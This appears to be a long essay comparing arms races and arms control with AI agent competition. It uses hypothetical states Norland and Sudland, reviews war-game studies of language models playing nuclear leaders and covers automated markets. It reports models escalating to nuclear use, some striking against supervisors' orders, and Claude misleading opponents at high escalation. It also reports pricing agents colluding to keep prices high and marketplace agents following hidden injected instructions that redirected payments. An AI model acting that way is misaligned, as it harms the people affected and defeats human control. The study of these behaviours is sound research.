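The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty mostly kept only to the limits that others could check. Ships were easier to count than to weigh, and several countries later built ships heavier than they admitted. The competition also moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty had not limited. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later. It had saved a great deal of money and probably prevented some bad feeling, but it couldn't satisfy the Japanese government, which wanted an empire.

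The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, which they soon reduced to one. Both had reason to agree because each felt threatened by the other's defences. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide what they were looking for. The treaty worked largely because missile defence needed radars the size of buildings, which took years to construct. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviets denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and took the radar down.

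The treaty survived that cheating for nearly two decades because the United States had found the radar long before it could make a difference. The Americans withdrew in 2002 because they wanted a missile defence, not because of verification. The treaty did not end the wider race. In 1972 both sides had also frozen the number of their missile launchers, but they went on to put more warheads on each missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball complains that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a replacement.

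### Where the comparison fails

The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty could count warships, and the superpowers could count radars. Norland and Sudland can't count AI agents in any useful way, since one agent might run as ten copies one day and ten thousand the next. The nearest equivalents to shipyards are chip factories and large data centres. A treaty on AI would probably have to limit those, or the drones and launchers that agents control, and leave most of the software itself uncontrolled.

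Copying also makes it harder to decide who must sign a treaty. In 1922 five governments owned nearly all the battleships that mattered. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. By contrast, a thief who copied Norland's agent could sell it to ten other countries within a month.

Adding rivals can make an arms race unstable even if no country becomes more aggressive. As Smith notes, Richardson's equations can be stable for each pair of countries but unstable for three together. Suppose each country has a restraint of 2 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 1.5. With two such countries, arms levels stabilize because 1.5 is less than 2. With three, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 3, which exceeds its restraint, so all three keep building up arms.

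Civilian and military uses of AI overlap much more than those of battleships did. The Washington treaty forbade preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, but a country could still give up battleships without disturbing its trade. Norland couldn't limit its most capable AI without affecting its banks, laboratories and hospitals. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because of this overlap and for several other reasons, including low barriers to entry and the impossibility of verification. The paper is preliminary, and "impossible" is too strong, since Sudland could at least inspect the ordinary program that stops Norland's launchers from firing across the border. But few of the conditions that helped the older treaties apply to software.

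The last difference is that the people in every past race could get tired, take fright or change their minds. Kempkey and colleagues note that none of the Cold War's proxy wars became a war between the great powers. They don't think this means the risk was low, and they credit communication between the rivals, decisions that took hours, nuclear limits that both sides recognised, and loose ties between patrons and the forces they backed. A local commander could be slow to carry out a reckless order, and a patron could deny having given it. An obedient agent that logged every instruction would remove both possibilities.

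Fear also helped restrain the Cold War arms race. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Military spending had strained the economy Gorbachev inherited, but that only partly explains his decisions, since he could have kept arming for years, as his predecessors had. In 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet forces by half a million men without waiting for the West to do the same. An AI agent ordered to preserve the balance of forces would have had no reason to suggest such a cut.

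Human feelings also started some of these races. Wilhelm loved warships and envied his British relatives their navy. An adviser without vanity might have told him that a fleet too small to beat Britain's would only make Britain an enemy. Norland's agent wouldn't want a fleet for its own sake, but if Norland's president did, the agent would probably help him build one.

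## How AI models behave when they play national leaders

Fear and second thoughts restrained some leaders during the Cold War, and an AI agent might have neither. Since 2024 researchers have tested how AI models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. The models often escalate. In the best-known study, all three models crossed the threshold for nuclear use in most of their games. We know much less about whether models escalate more than people would, because very few of these experiments had people play the same game.

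### The first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in charge of imaginary nations. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight nations for 14 turns. They could negotiate a trade deal, send a message, launch a cyberattack or use nuclear weapons, and another model described what happened next. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five models showed statistically significant early escalation, which was sometimes sudden. But peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

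The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, handled an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The study is the most direct evidence that models escalate more than people, but it tested old models in a single crisis in which nobody could use nuclear weapons.

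Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 newer models. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and those with better reasoning were no safer. If agents in the field behaved like this, ordering them to hold fire would not reliably prevent an attack.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a much more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

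On every turn, each model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move and privately chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, described in words, which Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. Territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, and a side won outright when it was 5 points ahead.

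| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| **Games won without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Games won with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages count each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself. The wins leave those games out.

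GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than any other model's when a game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, and its rivals learned to exploit its restraint. It crossed the threshold in all eight appearances with a deadline. In one of the games, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

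That game ended in all-out nuclear war, but GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen it. Under the rules of *AI Arms and Influence*, every move at a nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that would push it one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, although Payne describes it as a choice in some footnotes. The rule doesn't fully excuse GPT-5.2, because in the other game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war, so any accident would have started one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told in its instructions that its rival was about to strike.

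When Claude faced the same warning in another game, it reasoned somewhat like Petrov, noting that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it feared. It first returned its forces to their starting positions, then escalated gradually and won. In another scenario, about whether allies would stay loyal, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

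The models also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its moves. Claude's honesty in small disputes was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in big ones, which is a reason to doubt that agents could keep agreements.

Accidents may be the part of Payne's study most relevant to the security dilemma. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible had information that its move was an accident, and its prompt included a suggestion to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did. The rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression, much as frightened governments do in Jervis's spiral, and an explanation might not have changed their interpretation.

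### Did the models use nuclear weapons in 95% of the games?

The full text of Payne's study reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and that at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 (95%). Signalling includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Because the study gives 95% for both, the matching percentages don't show that Axios mistook threats for attacks.

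The true number of games with nuclear use may still be a little lower. Payne counted any move that scored 450 or more as crossing the threshold, but two of these moves, the strategic nuclear threat and the final nuclear warning, are only threats. He mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike although nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the number falls from 20 to 17.

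Opponents backed down 25% of the time after nuclear-level moves of any kind, including signals. Axios mistakenly reported this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons. For moves that crossed the tactical threshold, Payne gives 18% in one place and 4 out of 28, or 14%, in another. All of these figures support his conclusion that nuclear moves rarely made the other side retreat.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more habitual than it was. An average game involved about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, 96% of games would include at least one crossing. Even with a 2% chance, 47% of games would. A low rate per decision isn't very reassuring for Norland and Sudland, because a real crisis also involves many decisions, and a single nuclear strike could be catastrophic.

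### How far the game rewarded escalation

In the games Payne ran for *AI Arms and Influence*, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. He calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". But the rules gave the models little reason to concede. A game ended when one side was far enough ahead or surrendered, when both sides launched all-out war, or when time ran out. The two sides could not end it by agreeing on a settlement, so a side that conceded lost ground and got nothing in return. Khrushchev, by contrast, withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 in exchange for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey.

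One rule rewarded using a tactical nuclear weapon before threatening a strategic strike. Until someone had made a tactical strike, a strategic threat worth 850 counted as only 350 when the program calculated territory gains. Against an opponent at 100, the gap was 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 after it, so the same threat could gain about three times as much territory. Payne added this rule to keep a firebreak between threatening nuclear war and fighting one. The models couldn't see the scores, but they could see how much territory they had gained after each turn.

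The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In one about regime survival, they said that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". Even the mildest scenarios included a warning that backing down would encourage challenges elsewhere.

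The effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because Payne attached them to four scenarios, including those about a first strike and regime survival, and never to the ones about allies or rising powers. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in eight of eight with one. If each appearance is treated as independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But the calculation can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the more alarming story that came with it.

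Payne acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He mentions better evidence only briefly. In earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even when its instructions said that survival depended on striking first. That is the right comparison, but he doesn't say how many such games there were.

With a deadline, a rival also can't punish a betrayal on the final turn, because no rounds follow. Two of the games with deadlines ended in a winning nuclear strike on that turn. A real president who launched missiles on the last day of an ultimatum would still have to deal with the consequences.

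Each model also played a leader with an assigned personality. Alpha's president was young, cautious, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak, while Beta's premier was a dramatic, unpredictable risk-taker from a humble background. These are thinly disguised versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne presents Gemini as a "madman" that used unpredictability as a tool. But the instructions already described Beta's leader as unpredictable, whichever model played him, and according to a footnote, one of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's style came from Claude, playing Beta in a game against another instance of Claude.

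Payne replies that every model played both sides, and that the same personalities and scenarios produced very different behaviour from different models. He adds that if Cold War cues had determined the results, the models would have avoided nuclear war, as the real leaders did. These arguments are a good defence of his claim that the models differ, but a weaker one of his findings on the overall level of escalation, since the instructions could have made all three models more aggressive.

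People escalate in war games too. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, a 1983 American exercise called Proud Prophet, which involved senior officials, ended in a huge nuclear exchange. It would therefore be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game than with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne had no human players. He offers two possible explanations for the difference between the models and real leaders. The nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis since 1945 has put enough pressure on it to break it. The taboo may also rest partly on horror, which models can describe without feeling it.

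Leo Keay, a nuclear strategy researcher, makes a more general criticism in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*: he thinks abstract scenarios such as Payne's offer limited insight into how real wars escalate. He instead ran hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the conventional war, and their use usually stayed limited. Keay's exercises with people led him to similar conclusions. But he had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, so some of the agreement may come from that material. He also doesn't say how often the model used nuclear weapons.

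Payne told Axios that AI models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. He doesn't claim that armies are about to let chatbots launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). If these states keep their word, models will influence such decisions mainly through the advice and options they give leaders.

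### One model in four experiments

Jensen and colleagues tested this kind of advice. They wrote 76 crises for a nuclear-armed state and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models were not trying to win territory. Each model recommended the threat or use of nuclear force in 8% to 23% of its answers, and most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

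The models' advice was not very stable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models were most willing to recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons when they were advising North Korea, even though the situation was otherwise the same. Jensen and colleagues note that advising different countries differently may be sensible strategy. Norland's cabinet would still worry if it repeated a question about a nuclear crisis and got a different answer.

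In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) set a simpler problem. A model advised Alpha, one side in a board game, in the tenth and last round. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, and a launch guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation. The prompt told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent framed the decision as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The game framing probably makes the launch rates higher than they would be in a realistic setting, where some models might refuse to take part.

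Cobben and colleagues studied a much wider range of conflicts. Their 1,535 scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 379 games of chicken, and each model played against itself. Their results make it possible to follow GPT-5.2 through four experiments:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | How far to escalate, for up to 40 turns | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 1 of 6 appearances |
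| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | How far to escalate, for up to 12 to 20 turns | Crossed the threshold in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | What to advise a nuclear power | Like the other models, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers |
| Touchent | Whether to destroy a rival that couldn't retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Cobben and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate | Cooperated in 59% of scenarios |
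| Cobben and colleagues, chicken | Whether to give way | Reached the best joint outcome in 91% of scenarios |

These tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the design of the game clearly has a large effect on how GPT-5.2 behaves. Someone who saw only one row could conclude that the model was peaceful or that it was dangerous, depending on the row.

Behavior also varies by model. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. In the scenario about autonomous strike drones, Claude chose to limit them and Grok chose to speed up. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

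These findings may not hold from one version of a model to the next. Payne called Claude Sonnet 4 a calculating hawk, but Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score in Cobben and colleagues' tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the best. The later models may be more peaceful, or they may have played a more peaceful game. Cooperative models also did worse when Cobben and colleagues paired them with other models, which fits Payne's finding that rivals exploited GPT-5.2's restraint. A reliably cooperative model could be an excellent agent for Norland if Sudland used the same model, but a poor one if Sudland used a different model.

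### Changing the prompt

Small changes in wording can make models more aggressive. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, models reached the best joint outcome less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This made three of their eight models choose nuclear options more often.

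Other changes made models more restrained. Touchent found that some models launched much less often in Japanese. For example, when neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with an English prompt and 17% with a Japanese one. Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the model's reasoning made the difference, in a scenario where Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched, with 30 runs in each cell.

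| | No instruction about reasoning | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English prompt** | 40% | 93% | 37% |
| **Japanese prompt** | 0% | 80% | 7% |

An operator who added an instruction to reason in Japanese to the ordinary English prompt would reduce the launch rate only from 40% to 37%, a difference that could easily be chance. Touchent emphasises the larger fall, from 93% when the model was told to reason in English to 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. That comparison is fair because both prompts contained an instruction about reasoning, but the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

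Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons is more concerned with victims, so a model's reasoning in Japanese focuses more on harm to people. Some of the English runs fit this idea. Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. But it may have used moral language because it had already settled on restraint. The effect of using Japanese is also far from universal. Claude Sonnet still launched 90% of the time in Japanese when Alpha was losing, and five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

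The most helpful mediator in Cobben and colleagues' tests privately recommended an action to each side, so the models may simply have been following its advice. Messages and contracts were less dependable. In the game of chicken, messages between the players raised the rate of head-on crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models often drove straight on when told that the other driver would swerve. Norland should therefore be careful about announcing that it will back down, even if it wants to reduce tension.

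Changing a model's training might have a more lasting effect than changing its prompt. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers and rewarded harmless ones. If so, the training made the model need a stronger reason for nuclear escalation, such as certain defeat, but didn't forbid it. He can't check this from outside OpenAI. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model, rewarding only one for restraint, and having both play the same games.

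### How to separate the model from the game

A better experiment would change one feature of the game at a time and have people play every version. Researchers could keep Payne's scenarios but run each with and without a deadline. They could also use two scoring rules, one that counts only territory and one that subtracts points for deaths and destruction. Military officers, officials and AI models would each play all four versions. They would face the same scripted opponent, because a reckless opponent can make a cautious player look reckless too.

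Suppose the games without a deadline had these results:

| Share of games with nuclear use | Only territory counts | Deaths count too |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 50% | 10% |
| **Model A** | 90% | 50% |
| **Model B** | 50% | 10% |
| **Model C** | 90% | 10% |

Model A would have a real tendency to escalate, because it uses nuclear weapons 40 percentage points more often than people under either kind of scoring. Model B would be no more dangerous than people, so the game would be the cause of any alarming result. Model C would be as careful as people when the scoring counted deaths and far more ruthless when it didn't. Norland could use Model C safely only if its ministers told it everything they cared about.

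Detecting differences this large doesn't require many games. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 90%, researchers would need about 17 games in each group, compared with about 95 for the difference between 40% and 60%. AI models can play that many games cheaply, but recruiting enough senior officials would be hard. Researchers should also repeat each game with each model, since Jensen and colleagues found that models often change their answers.

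Experiments can't reproduce the stakes of a real war, for models or for people, but they can make it less obvious that the situation is a game. Cobben and colleagues used another AI model to check their models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour. It found such signs in only 0.34% of cases, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. An army could get closer to real conditions by putting an agent into an ordinary staff exercise, giving it the same messages and tools as the officers, and comparing its recommendations with theirs when the simulated enemy starts moving its missiles.

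## What automated competition in markets shows

Simulated wars have no real stakes, but software has competed against other software for real money for more than twenty years. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where programs replaced floor traders. It shows how much rivals will spend to be slightly faster than each other, and how quickly automated systems can fail. But some competing programs have learned to cooperate by keeping prices high together, without being instructed to.

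### Racing to be first

Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell shares in a British company at £10.02 when news from Chicago suggests they are now worth £10.06. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles their messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer makes 4p a share at the seller's expense. Traders call this sniping. Every firm saw the same news, so only speed matters. If six firms, including the seller, are equally fast, the seller cancels in time only one time in six.

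*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares the price in Chicago of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the price in New York of a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices should move together, but one often lags by a few thousandths of a second. A typical chance to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit available each time hardly changed. Traders had become much faster, partly because a new cable between the two cities, built for about $300 million, cut 3 milliseconds from the round trip. They were still competing for the same profits of roughly $75 million a year.

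A simple example shows why they kept spending. Suppose two firms compete for $20 million a year, and a faster link costs $6 million. The firm's own profit comes first in each cell, in millions:

| | Rival keeps its old link | Rival buys the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its old link** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Firm buys the faster link** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each firm does $4 million better by buying, whatever its rival does, so both buy and end up with $4 million each instead of the $10 million each would have if neither bought. When a faster link goes on sale the next year, they face the same choice again. Norland and Sudland faced the same prisoner's dilemma over delegation.

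Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's records of failed messages to identify the losers too. Over nine weeks in 2015, the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first but lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

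The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about 22% of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Firms that offer to trade charge everyone slightly more to cover what they lose to snipers, and ending the races would reduce this cost of trading by about 17%. Investors still pay less to trade than they did when people ran the markets, so automation helped them overall, but less than it would have without the races.

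As a remedy, Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. A lead of 5 millionths of a second would then matter only about one time in 20,000, and firms would have to compete on price. Any exchange could impose this on everyone who trades there, but exchanges make money from the competition for speed by selling fast data feeds and space next to their computers.

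### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours using both people and programs that considered price.

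High-speed traders bought some of the contracts at first. They avoid holding many for long, so at 2:41 they began selling aggressively, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster. If high-speed traders passed 100,000 contracts among themselves, the program would sell another 9,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Buyers' orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

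At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The mutual fund's program kept selling as prices rose, until about 2:51, so the pause worked without anyone fixing the program that had set off the fall.

Pauses of a different kind made matters worse for individual shares. Many of the firms that usually stood ready to buy had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far. This made sense for each firm, but when so many stopped at once, some shares had no serious buyers or sellers left. Orders were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and some shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. By three o'clock most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

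Pausing helped when one exchange imposed it on everyone, but it did harm when firms chose separately to pause. This is discouraging for Norland, which can build a pause only into its own forces.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, conclude that high-speed traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling to the last available buyers before slower traders could. In the later published version, they found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Their programs' normal behaviour was harmful in an abnormal market. An army that tested its agents only in peacetime conditions could miss the same kind of fault.

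Deception may also have contributed to the crash. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. American prosecutors said he helped cause the crash, though economists disagree about how much his orders mattered.

Trading halts can backfire when traders can predict them. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. The regulator then suspended the rule. Commanders might similarly rush to attack if they knew that an automatic pause was about to begin.

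### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the fault developed over nine years.

Knight's system for sending orders contained an old feature that broke up a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was filled. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't retest the feature. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on its eight servers, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old feature. A technician failed to install the new code on one server, and nobody checked his work.

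Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on the old feature, which no longer had a counter to stop it. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, while Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

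Senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. While trying to fix the problem, its engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old feature on those as well. The human supervisors had the time and authority to intervene, but they made things worse because they didn't understand what the software was doing.

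A simple automatic check might have saved Knight. The SEC criticised it for not comparing the orders leaving its system with the orders coming in. Norland could similarly block its air-defence agent from launching more than, say, three interceptors for each object on the radar. This would only require comparing the two counts, not judging whether the agent was right.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

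If competing agents always fought, automated shops would undercut each other until they made almost no profit. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found the opposite in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each is worth. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

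new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is how quickly the program learns, and δ is how much weight it gives the next round compared with this one. Calvano and colleagues gave each program a memory of the previous round's prices, so it could learn to respond to a price cut.

Suppose two supermarkets each earn $10,000 a day if both charge a high price for milk and $6,000 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $13,000 that day. After either store cuts its price, both pricing programs charge the low price for one day and then return to the high one. A supermarket that cuts its price therefore gains $3,000 today and loses $4,000 tomorrow. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, tomorrow's loss counts as $3,800 today, so cutting doesn't pay. A program can learn this by trial and error without any concept of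 a cartel.

In the experiments, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over ordinary competition. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, a punishment it had learned, and over the next several rounds both gradually went back to the high price. With more rivals the effect was weaker, but four programs still earned 56% of the extra monopoly profit.

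There are good reasons to doubt that firms could use these programs. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and at one price a day, 400,000 rounds would take about 1,100 years. Competitors could also exploit them. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparent collusion comes from programs that stop experimenting too soon, before they discover that cutting prices would raise profits. Shoppers would pay too much whether the collusion is real or only apparent, but a program that has just stopped experimenting too soon is less likely to resist a clever rival.

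Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the danger extends beyond simulations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) studied the market after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster. Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. An earlier version of the study put that increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both had adopted, which fits the idea that the programs were learning. But the researchers could only infer which stations had the software, and they couldn't see how it set prices.

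### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need a thousand years of practice to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms an agent and told it in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales, but could not communicate in any other way. Nothing in the instructions suggested punishing price cuts or avoiding price wars, or indicated that the competitor was a computer. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

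The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high under both, but the first version led the two firms to earn almost as much together as a monopoly would. A regulator would probably find nothing wrong with either version.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They reset an experiment to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then chose a substantially higher price. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that the written reasoning affected the price.

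More intelligent agents may not help shoppers. In their 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues got the same result with GPT-5.2, the model that escalated sharply in Payne's nuclear games when there was a deadline. They also cite Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills started more price wars. More capable agents might fight less because they can better foresee what they would lose.

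American law mostly punishes agreements to fix prices, so it is unclear how the law should treat two programs that reach high prices without an agreement. Officials don't intend to let firms blame their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026.

### Agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Researchers have also begun to test agents that negotiate on behalf of people, which is a broader task than setting prices. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents reached more deals and generally did better, while dominant agents tended to claim a larger share of the deals they reached. These results resemble findings about human negotiators, which gives some support to the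 hopeful view that agents can settle disputes. However, participants risked nothing worse than a poor score if their agents failed to reach a deal.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger artificial market that Microsoft researchers built. In it, 100 agents acting for customers looked for restaurants and builders among 300 agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. If real shopping agents behaved like this, businesses would spend money on replying faster instead of on better food or building work, much as traders do on cables. Some of the models also accepted fake credentials or followed hidden instructions that redirected their payments.

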